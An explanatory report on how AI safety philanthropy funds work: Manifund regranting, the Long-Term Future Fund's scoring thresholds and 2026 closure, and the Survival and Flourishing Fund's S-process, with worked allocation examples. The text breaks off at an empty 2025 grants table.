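# Regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds in AI safety philanthropy

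## Why AI safety funders built faster ways to give

AI safety philanthropy is private giving to research, policy work and training meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Since 2017, other donors have set up channels that can pay out faster or in smaller amounts. Some pool many donors' money and have a small committee allocate it, some give individuals a budget and let them choose the grants, and others advance money to a project before a regular funding round has finished evaluating it.

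By July 2023, Joseph Bloom had spent six months as an independent researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He then received $25,000, enough for six more months, through Manifund, a charity that publishes its grants online. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, he used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for this research, and to work with Google DeepMind. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

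Someone in the same position whose savings run out in a few weeks has a poor chance with Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. In its May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the organisation estimated that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Nobody could do that with grants of $25,000, because it would take 1,200 of them, or about five every working day. Coefficient does occasionally make small grants. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* reproduces the entry for one of $5,000 in November 2024.

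### The steps of an ordinary grant

Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself. A staff member (the grant investigator) hears of a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note to senior colleagues, who decide whether to continue investigating. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that this early sign-off is meant to spare grantees from spending weeks making the case for a grant the foundation doesn't want.

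The funder then investigates what the person plans to do, what could go wrong, and what they would do with more or less money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, this takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year grants. Internal approval often takes another week or two. Coefficient then formally recommends the grant, usually to an outside charity that holds the money, and the charity runs its own legal checks before paying. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and US charities, 40 days for foreign charities and 76 days for foreign universities.

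For an individual, these figures add up to a wait of roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment, most of it spent on the investigation. Every grant has to go through the legal stage, although it stops almost none of them, since more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient had conditionally approved went on to receive funding.

How long that legal stage takes depends much more on who receives the money, and in what form, than on the amount. Open Philanthropy told applicants that a standard grant to a US charity took a few weeks and an hour or two of the grantee's time, while lobbying, an unusual structure, a university or a foreign recipient could extend it to a few months. Neither this stage nor payment is shorter for a $20,000 grant than for a $2 million one. The Mott Foundation's *Grant Acceptance and Payments* describes the payment routine at a general-purpose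 American foundation, where staff check that the right officer signed the acceptance letter and send payments about every two weeks.

Small grants can even be harder to process than large ones, because they often go to people without an institution behind them. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that specialised in small grants, announced its closure in August 2026. Its lead manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the unusual grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or to work close to policy, had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Coefficient's 22-day median for individuals suggests that a funder with enough staff can make grants to them routine.

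Funders investigate larger grants more, but far less per dollar. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, compared two grants it had received, of $150,000 and $1.5 million, in *Different Levels of Vetting Based on Grant Size* (2022). The larger grant involved only about 1.5 times as much vetting, so the smaller one received nearly seven times as much per dollar. This is one recipient's impression of two grants, but vetting per dollar very likely does fall as grants get larger.

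Applying also takes up applicants' time. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* set rates for that time in cases where staff had asked a lot of an applicant and then declined the grant. The rates were up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each hour after that. At the maximum rates, the typical 20 hours come to $5,000, which is 25% of a $20,000 grant but 0.25% of a $2 million grant. A small application shouldn't need 20 hours, but even ten would come to $2,500, or 12.5% of the $20,000 grant.

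A funder can be right to investigate large grants closely and approve small ones on much less evidence, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose full vetting costs $10,000 per application and catches every worthless project, while light vetting costs $1,000 and catches none. Light vetting saves $9,000 on each application but wastes the whole grant on each worthless project. With grants of $20,000, it saves money overall if fewer than 45% of the projects are worthless (9,000 divided by 20,000). With grants of $2 million, it does so only if fewer than 0.45% are. The calculation leaves out projects that do active harm, and even a small grant can lead to serious harm.

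A foundation with plenty of money and few staff can also make fewer, larger grants. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, wrote that Open Philanthropy favored this in its early days because time was its scarcest resource, and larger grants let it give away more for the same amount of checking. Even the seed grants he had in mind for untested teams were $100,000 to $250,000, four to ten times what Bloom received.

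Coefficient has since become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the organisation had approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Large foundations can therefore speed up. But Coefficient says staff time is still its main constraint, so it makes sense for a grantmaker who saves a week to spend it on another $10 million grant before turning to four hundred small ones.

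### Pooled funds, regranting and the terms around them

A pooled fund takes money from many donors, and a small team or committee spends it on their behalf. EA Funds runs several such funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It points out that a solo donor bears nearly the full overhead on every grant, while a fund builds one system for checks and payments and uses it for hundreds of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

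In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who chooses the grants without a committee. Manifund, where most regranting in AI safety now happens, says it can get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation when necessary. This mostly saves time on investigation, because ideally the regrantor already knows the person and their work. Manifund's staff still check that each grant is legal and benefits the public, and its *Process for selecting grantees* requires recipients to promise, for instance, not to intervene in election campaigns. Large foundations also give individual staff some of this freedom. Under a rule that Toner described in 2017, each Open Philanthropy program officer could allocate up to a tenth of their grantmaking with much lighter approval.

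Two legal arrangements come up throughout this report. A donor-advised fund is an account held at a charity. The donor recommends grants from the account, and the charity checks the recommendations and makes the final decision. From mid-2015, most of Open Philanthropy's grants came from such a fund, which is why its staff spoke of "recommending" grants. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charity status, so a researcher like Bloom can take donations without founding a charity.

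Nearly all of these channels also believe in hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little in the hope that a few will achieve enough to make up for the rest. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this to a venture capital firm's portfolio and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but might adopt.

The Long-Term Future Fund came first, in 2017, when few other funders worked on AI safety. In 2019 *EA is vetting-constrained*, an essay on the wider effective altruism movement, argued that the movement lacked people to evaluate new projects more than it lacked money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began that same year, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It uses software to combine the judgements of several evaluators. The FTX Future Fund gave regranting budgets to individuals in 2022 and ended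 that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Manifund's regranting started in 2023, as did Lightspeed Grants, which offered $5 million in its first round and accepted requests for $5,000 or more. In July 2026 some of the people behind Lightspeed launched a successor, Lightcone Commons, for many funders at once. Their announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, argues that many of the most effective grants are small. A month later the Long-Term Future Fund said it was closing, and EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund to take over much of its work.

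### More good work, or weaker projects?

Donors want to know whether these channels funded good work that would otherwise have waited or gone unfunded, or mainly funded projects that a more careful funder had reason to refuse. The answer depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. A channel's throughput is the money it moves in a given time, and its useful throughput is the part that reaches worthwhile projects that would otherwise have received funding later, in part or not at all.

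In the comments on Coefficient's recruiting post, a reader who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote that the fund hires evaluators for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars on fairly common-sense grounds. The reader argued that either this works and is easy, so Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it is hard, so the fund does more harm than good and should stop.

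Coefficient replied that a good organisation might still be short of money for several reasons. It might want funders other than Coefficient. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for Coefficient's staff to have time to consider it. Or it might be able to do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's standard. A faster funder is useful in the first three cases, but in the last it accepts weaker projects. The dilemma fails because all four can be true of different grants in the same round. Coefficient added that it had specific information that counted against some of the fund's grantees, which is the sort of thing a quick evaluator would miss.

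The standard in that last case is a quality bar, meaning the expected value per dollar of the weakest grant that a funder will still make. It is easy to confuse with the quality of the average grant. Suppose a fund makes four grants of equal size, worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 per dollar. The average is 5 and the bar is 2, but a donor who adds money now buys the fifth project on the list, which the fund judged to be worth less than 2. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) warned donors about this mistake. According to the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, additional money would pay for work of similar or slightly lower quality than the applications it had only just accepted or refused. One promising application that the fund turned down asked for $25,000, the same sum that Bloom received, to continue research on a language model that plays chess. Bloom's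 grant is evidence about regranting at its best, but the chess project is closer to what one more donation would have bought.

Funders can also use a different bar without lowering it. For example, a $25,000 grant with a 5% chance of producing work worth $1 million and a 95% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of $50,000, or $2 per dollar granted, the same as a $25,000 grant certain to produce work worth $50,000. A fund that makes many such bets will see most of them fail, but it may still have chosen as well as a cautious fund. Smaller grants don't imply laxer standards either. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making small, quick grants in 2026, wrote in *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that its bar had if anything gone up, though few funders would announce that they had lowered theirs. Funders may also pass over a project for reasons other than its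 quality. Manifund says that Open Philanthropy sometimes saw a good opportunity but could not take it because of the risk to its reputation.

One sign that fast grants are useful is that later funders, who have more time to investigate, support the same projects. In October 2023, a Manifund regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Other funders' support is not such a sign if it came before the regrant. Manifund is less excited about its regrants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already provided $2 million.

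Later funding can also be misleading evidence of an early grant's value. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* concedes that Timaeus, a research group it backed at the start, would probably have raised its later money anyway. If so, the regrant helped Timaeus move faster, which has some value, but Timaeus would have existed without it. Manifund also thinks its regrantors' public comments helped Timaeus raise more. If they did, Timaeus benefited, but the later funders' approval was not a fully independent check on the first grant.

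Work lost to delay would be more direct evidence that speed matters. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that applicants who can't get money in time may take a PhD place or a safer job. If this is common, many people who waited a long time or narrowly missed out on funding should have dropped their projects. Speed mattered less than its advocates think if most of them did the work anyway.

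Weak results, even after allowing for risk, would be a sign that a funder had lowered its bar, but they are stronger evidence when the funder has made many grants. If each grant has a 5% chance of a large success, there is a 36% chance that 20 grants produce none, and a 0.6% chance that 100 grants produce none. A regrantor with no large successes from 20 grants may therefore have been unlucky, but a fund with none from several hundred is very unlikely to have had bad luck alone.

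## The Long-Term Future Fund: a committee spending a shared pot

A committee of part-time fund managers, usually about five, decided how to spend the money that donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds handled the donations and payments.

At first the committee worked in rounds. In April 2019, its members voted independently, discussed the results and settled on grants worth $923,150. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes these as only recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed the fund. CEA still had to check that each grant suited its charitable purposes and that it could pay the recipient.

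Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. Bergal guesses in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that this helped the fund a lot, because it brought in projects that other funders never saw. It also gave the fund far more work. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and accepted 34, for about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 and accepted 263, for about $9.1 million.

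### From the form to the payment

The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator. This manager weighed the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 post on marginal grants, the fund approved a grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time.

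Suppose the investigator gives a project 4 and a colleague gives it 2. The average is 3, which is above the 2.9 threshold, so the project passes. If another colleague also gives it 2, the average drops to 2.67 and the project fails. Averaging also works against projects that divide the committee. Scores of 5 and 0 average 2.5 and fail, while two scores of 3 pass. The rule is awkward for a fund that expects most of its impact to come from a few unusual successes, since unusual projects are likely to divide opinion.

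The managers rarely had the chance to disagree. By 2023, most applications went to a single manager, and the chair then checked the decision. Most grants thus depended on the judgement of two people, which is closer to regranting than the word "committee" suggests. But a regrantor can seek out projects and ignore the rest, whereas the fund's managers had to work through the applications they received.

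The scores were rough. Managers tried to judge whether an application would clear the threshold and didn't spend time deciding whether an obviously good project deserved a 4 or a 5. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much better the fund's best grants looked than its average ones.

Managers couldn't spend long on each application. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, estimated in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At 2,000 hours per full-time year, that would have allowed about three and a half hours, including administration, for each of 878 applications, whether funded or rejected. An ordinary Coefficient Giving investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time alone.

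After the managers approved a grant, it went through a legal review. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a smaller fund that uses the same scoring method, sends approved grants to reviewers who know charity law and says almost all of them pass. Legal review can also affect which grants reach this stage, because managers learn not to bring forward ones that will cause trouble. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund at the end, wrote in its closing announcement that over time he had shaped what he was willing to consider around CEA's operations.

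The fund's host also affected which applicants got an answer first. EA Funds and CEA had become separate projects within a larger charity, Effective Ventures. When that charity began winding down, Parikh and colleagues announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the two would leave it as a single organisation called CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. In its undated *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds told applicants that it was giving priority to registered charities "for operational reasons" after a pause in grantmaking. Individuals, whom the fund had specialised in supporting, could still apply but had to allow extra time, and many had no other income while they waited.

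Running costs were low. EA Funds paid out about $35 million across its four funds in 2022 and spent roughly $700,000, or 2% of that, on operations. Most of the operations money went to Effective Ventures for payments, legal work and technology. Grantmakers could claim $60 an hour, but many worked for free, so the 2% leaves out time that they and their employers contributed.

### Managers with other jobs

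The fund chose managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, arguing that grantmaking aimed at the long-term future gives very little feedback. A grantmaker may never find out whether a project reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but someone who mostly does AI safety research at least finds out which ideas fail. Parikh added in 2026 that full-time grantmakers rarely know any one area deeply, which makes it hard for them to back a promising idea that most people in the field dismiss.

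This is plausible, though hard to test. The drawback was that managers had limited time for the fund, generally 3 to 10 hours a week. Five permanent managers left during Bergal's time there, mostly to concentrate on their other work. New managers needed more of the chair's help, so each departure added to her workload while applications were multiplying. Under the open form, managers also faced deadlines all year instead of three busy periods they could plan around.

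The collapse of FTX in November 2022 brought in more applicants and made each decision harder because less money was available. Bergal wrote that the fund became much less reliable and slower to respond. Managers also stopped discussing grants with each other, which she described as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The public also learned less about the grants. Bergal stopped requiring detailed written reports because managers were overwhelmed with applications, and a database of short entries replaced the reports. She also stopped requiring every grantee to agree to publication. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. Bergal thought the changes were worth the loss of transparency because they freed time and attracted some applicants who needed privacy. As a result, though,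 outsiders can't check some of the fund's judgements.

The fund struggled to add more managers. When Bergal tried bringing in people she considered weaker, she had to reread applications because she didn't know how far to trust their summaries. A commenter on her post asked why the fund found hiring so hard when the FTX Future Fund and Manifund seemed to recruit part-time grantmakers easily. She answered that regrantors choose which grants to make and when, while her managers had to spend a certain number of hours each week on a queue of applications. Adam Gleave, for example, had left the fund but was a regrantor at Manifund.

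Busy experts may dislike working through a queue of applications more than they dislike grantmaking itself, but open applications help a fund find people whom nobody on the committee knows. Bergal thought the fund could switch to regranting but would then miss a number of good applications. One person who worked for both the fund and Open Philanthropy estimated in the question session that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. That suggests the fund's application process reached people the largest funder wasn't considering. Those people may still have had other ways to get money, and Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research at the time.

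A former manager who replied to Bergal doubted that the form had opened the fund up very much. Because managers had so little time, they relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions, and applicants they already knew were much more likely to get funded. They also found new organisations with large budgets hard to assess, so they tended to fund individuals or lean on Open Philanthropy's opinion. The former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. In October 2023, the fund advertised for a full-time chair (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*).

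### How the bar moved with the money

In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the fund's money, and from 2021 Bergal worked there while chairing the fund. Both organisations wanted to be more independent of each other. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match, adding $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Bergal agreed to step down as chair. The match also solved a problem for other donors. Previously, if they gave the fund an extra dollar, Open Philanthropy could give it a dollar less, and their dollar would in effect have gone to Open Philanthropy.

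At the same time, donations had fallen. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (EAIF is the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of EA Funds' four funds), Zhang and Parikh (2023) calculated how much the LTFF needed. They wanted to spend $1 million a month for six months, plus $200,000 on running costs, for a total of $6.2 million. Without an appeal, they expected about $700,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.1 million. That left $4.1 million to raise. Another $1.05 million from donors would bring in the remaining $2.1 million in matching funds, and the last $950,000 would have to come from unmatched donations.

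The fund coped with less money mainly by raising its threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. To show donors what this meant, Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, ranked six months of applications and worked out which ones each budget would cover. They then combined real applications into fictional ones to protect the applicants.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A fictional grant that this budget would add |
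|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about the importance of this century into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to try a more theoretical kind of AI safety research, after an earlier training grant had produced little |

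By its own ranking, the fund accepted weaker projects when it had more money. Many donors would hesitate over the $85,000 grant in particular. At $10 million, which would have meant a lower bar than the fund had ever used, the list includes $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think was important. Zhang and Parikh said the fund would refuse projects it expected to do harm, however much money it had. Their list is only a rough guide, because the scores were imprecise away from the threshold and the descriptions leave out most of what the managers knew about each applicant.

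Zhang also described a common borderline case in which a recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months of funding for independent research. A mentor likes the idea, but the fund's managers don't find it compelling, and nothing else about the applicant stands out. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund would therefore have approved it in October 2022 but rejected it two months later.

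The bar moved this much partly because the fund chose not to save. It evened out its spending over a few months but not over years, so it would spend a windfall by seeking more applications and lowering the bar. Zhang and Parikh wrote that the fund did this because its managers weren't experts on when to spend, it couldn't invest its reserves as aggressively as a wealthy donor could, and donors had complained about money sitting unspent. But the policy left applicants exposed to changes in donors' fortunes. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tries to make the best grants it can over decades.

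The number and quality of applications also influenced the threshold. The fund accepted 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the year to March 2023. For most of that year the threshold was 2.0, the lowest the fund has reported, which may explain part of the increase. But Zhang and Parikh also said that applications had become better and more numerous. Before November 2022, the fund had never received enough applications above 2.0 to spend $7.5 million in six months, but by August 2023 they thought it could spend that much.

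Some evidence suggests that the shortage held up good work. Habryka wrote that the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many came from people who had just finished MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, and wanted to continue the work they had started there. Habryka was asking for donations, so he had a reason to talk up the grants. But he also said that he had reservations about the fund and was unsure whether it could use more than about $2 million well, which makes his claim about the $1.3 million more credible.

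While it waited for donations, the fund held on to some applications that would have passed under the old threshold and tried to interest other funders in them. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found this implausible because many of the grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half now and half when the large donors returned. This seems right about the cash, since half-payments would let the fund start more projects at once, but someone would have to leave a job relying on money that the fund didn't yet have. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, had already said that delayed payments would cause many problems.

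By 13 September, the fund's appeal had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough for about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what the managers wanted to spend. Zhang and Parikh estimated the money would cover everything in the $1 million tier and about half of what the $5 million tier added. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

### Why the managers closed it

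By the time the fund closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants, nearly a third of them in the year to March 2023. It still had about $3.7 million, and Parikh wrote that the managers could spend this without significantly lowering their standards for grants, so the fund did not close for lack of money or projects.

His first reason was that by 2026 he and the other managers thought their other work was more valuable than the fund. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, the new platform for funders. The fund had always depended on people whose main work was elsewhere. There were also many more funders than in 2017, several of them making large numbers of grants for technical research, policy and career changes.

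The second was the legal and reputational risk that unusual grants created for CEA. Parikh thought it was reasonable for CEA to limit this risk, but he didn't want to work within those limits.

Parikh also doubted that evaluators' hours were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He argued that the field needed people who could notice important things that others underrated and act on them quickly, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to become such a person. A shortage of evaluators' time did cause much of the fund's own trouble, but Parikh was writing about how to spend billions, and faster decisions on small grants would do little to answer that question.

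EA Funds could have kept the name and hired new managers. Parikh opposed this because he thought that the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team would have inherited a reputation it hadn't earned. If the results did come mainly from the managers, donors can learn less from the record about pooled funds in general, because another fund could copy the form, the scores and the threshold and still do much worse.

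The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, for existing applicants and for projects in Lightcone Commons' first round. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund at CEA. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were a minor concern and that, in such a small field, the people allocating the money would often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients. The former manager had made much the same complaint about the fund in 2023, so moving the money to a new platform under some of the same people won't remove the problem.

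### The smaller funds and the successor

Some of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the ARM Fund, which is also one of the funders in Lightcone Commons. In 2023, EA Funds wanted a program for donors who cared about catastrophic risks from AI but not about effective altruism or the long-term future more broadly, and the ARM Fund serves that purpose. Its threshold is probably between 2.5 and 3, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2023. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools money from several donors, and it focuses on opportunities that come up at short notice and need a quick decision.

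The Transformative AI Fund is the Long-Term Future Fund's successor at EA Funds. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full time and was hiring a full-time colleague at the launch. This arrangement is close to what the former manager had recommended, and it reverses the old fund's main design choice. Parikh, an adviser to the new fund, had just argued that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views.

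The new fund has kept the open application process. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Individuals can still apply, but the fund puts more emphasis on starting organisations. In its launch post, EA Funds argued that the field already has many courses and fellowships to train people, but too few organisations to employ them or to use large new donations if they arrive. The post also argued that more people would try to found organisations if they could count on early money instead of facing months of uncertain fundraising.

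The new fund's seed grant is about $1 million, the amount the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to spend each month in 2023. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a December 2024 defence of the old fund, put the minimum useful budget at well over $1 million a year and estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. The new fund will have to raise more money soon to do the old fund's job.

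Lundin's team declined to promise a response time until it had figures it was confident in, and asked donors to judge it by its quarterly reports. It promised the first report before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early October. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, had recommended the Long-Term Future Fund after evaluating it in 2023. Its *Transformative AI Fund* says that this conclusion doesn't carry over to the new team and that Giving What We Can will probably evaluate the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2027. It counts the old managers' decision to give up about $1 million that they could have given out as grants as a good sign, though Parikh's role as adviser means that this wasn't an outsider's endorsement.

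## The S-process: how the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns judgements into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives each of its evaluators (called recommenders) a share of the money, and its software allocates that share to whatever the recommender values most. A project that divides opinion therefore has a better chance at SFF than it had at the Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged its managers' scores.

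Almost all of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, traces his wealth to Skype, cryptocurrency and early investments in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) estimates that he has helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects. SFF's grants therefore depend heavily on his priorities, the first of which is to stop AI from causing human extinction. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of that year's money went to work on AI.

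### How a round works

Charities, university groups and companies can apply to SFF, but a researcher working alone needs a fiscal sponsor first. The recommenders are guaranteed to consider only applicants who win a speculation grant, an advance from a separate group of evaluators.

Tallinn chooses six to twelve recommenders for each round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has been a recommender four times, described their work in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). They held three or four three-hour meetings to discuss the applications. Between meetings they read, emailed people who knew the applicants and interviewed some applicants by phone.

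Recommenders draw a marginal value function for each project rather than proposing a grant size. This curve shows how much the next dollar to the project is worth, given what it has already received. The curve normally slopes down, because a project usually spends its first money on its most important work. For example, a recommender might place a high value on the first $100,000 for a research group, because it pays the founder's salary, and half as much per dollar on the next $200,000, which pays two junior staff. Beyond $300,000, the curve might drop to zero.

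Recommenders draw these curves without knowing how much money they will have. Tallinn sets the amounts near the end of the round, using his own curves for how much he values giving the next dollar to each recommender. The software lets him see how the grants would change if he trusted one recommender more and another less. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed the procedure with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

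Once Tallinn has divided the money among the recommenders, the software cycles through them until the money runs out. At each turn, it allocates $1,000 of one recommender's money to the project that recommender now values most, based on what everyone has given so far. Any speculation grant a project has already received counts towards its total. Tallinn still has the final say, and in 2025 the process let him adjust the amounts at the end.

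### An example with two recommenders

Suppose two recommenders, R1 and R2, have $100,000 each, and the software allocates money in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much each recommender values the first and second $50,000 a project receives, whoever provides it.

| Project | R1, first $50,000 | R1, second $50,000 | R2, first $50,000 | R2, second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
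| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

R1 goes first and gives $50,000 to A, at a value of 10. R2 gives $50,000 to C, at a value of 9. R1 then compares A's second step, worth 6, with B's first, worth 7, and chooses B. R2 gives the last $50,000 to C, whose second step is worth 6. A and B get $50,000 each, and C gets $100,000. The result would be the same if R2 went first.

A committee that pooled the $200,000 and ranked every step by its average value would choose differently. The averages are 7.5 and 4 for A, 5.5 and 3 for B, and 5 and 3 for C. The money covers the four steps with the highest averages, so A would get $100,000, and B and C would get $50,000 each.

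C gets twice as much money when the recommenders take turns as it does under averaging, although R1 thinks it is almost worthless. R2 is C's champion, meaning an evaluator who values it enough to fund it alone, and R1's low opinion doesn't affect how R2's money is spent. Even if R1 thought C would do serious harm and could enter −10 for both steps, C would still get $100,000, whereas under averaging it would get nothing. To stop the grant, R1 would have to change R2's mind or persuade Tallinn to intervene.

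Taking turns also removes the need to compare one person's numbers with another's. If R2 multiplied every value by ten, the grants would stay the same, because the software only compares R2's values with each other. Under averaging, the same change would give C its full $100,000 and leave less for A.

Recommenders can still gain by misreporting their values in other ways. Suppose R2 values A's first step at 8 instead of 5. If both recommenders are honest, the grants don't change. But if R1 pretends that A is worthless, R1's $100,000 all goes to B, and R2 pays for A's first step instead of C's second. R1 gains B's second step, worth 3 to R1, and loses only C's second step, worth nothing to R1. This is risky because if R2 values A's first step at only 5, A, which R1 likes best, gets no money.

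In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the S-process to some extent, but he thinks it would be obvious if they did. He credits SFF with shutting out people who try. The process thus relies partly on recommenders wanting Tallinn to invite them back.

### Why large requests did well

In 2021, a recommender could set only three things for each project: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and the concavity, or how far the curve between those two points bowed outwards. By default, the curve was a straight line.

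This favoured applicants who asked for a lot. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a charity called Acme at 10, and has enough money to fund everything worth more than 8. If Acme asks for $100,000, its line falls from 10 to 0 over that amount and reaches 8 at $20,000, so Acme gets $20,000. If it asks for $500,000 and the recommender accepts that as the endpoint, the line reaches 8 at $100,000, so Acme gets five times as much.

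A recommender could try to correct for this by changing the concavity, but Mowshowitz found it hard to give an applicant high priority for its first $100,000 and little or none after that. By 2024, recommenders could build the curve from several straight segments. Acme's curve could then fall from 10 to 9 over the first $100,000 and drop to 0 by $110,000. With the same cut-off of 8, Acme would get about $101,000 whether it had asked for $100,000 or $500,000.

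### What applicants learned to do

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz wrote publicly that the S-process rewarded applicants who asked for large sums and told a simple story that raised no worries about harm and connected them to people the recommenders trusted. In 2024 he read many applications that did this, often from organisations asking for far more than they had ever spent.

He therefore went through the applications once just to judge whether the requests were a sensible size, and tried to reward modest ones. He considered how long the money was meant to last, whether it would cover all or part of the budget, and how fast the organisation planned to grow. He guessed that asking for more still helped a little on average, but it had backfired with at least one recommender.

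Mowshowitz also gave less weight to large grants for organisations that could raise money elsewhere. His main example was METR, which tests what frontier AI models can do. He thought its work was excellent, but funders with no connection to SFF thought so too. Adjustments like this one increase the amount of useful work that SFF funds.

He had no such fix for recommenders' caution. He found it hard to get people to back abstract mathematics that might change the world, or policy projects that looked too ambitious but might work. Organisations that return for more money have to keep proving themselves, and even a huge success earns them little extra if funders already meet their requests in full. The S-process should suit unusual projects because they need only one recommender's support, but it can't help a project if every recommender prefers something safer.

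### The 2025 round

SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023. In 2024 it divided its recommenders for the main annual round into three tracks. The Main Track has six recommenders and covers everything. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track is meant to give more weight to preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track to using AI to help people who have little power. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track in 2024, complained that he could compare notes with only two other people, which made it harder to divide up the reading.

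In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants, far above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down the total by recommender.

| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
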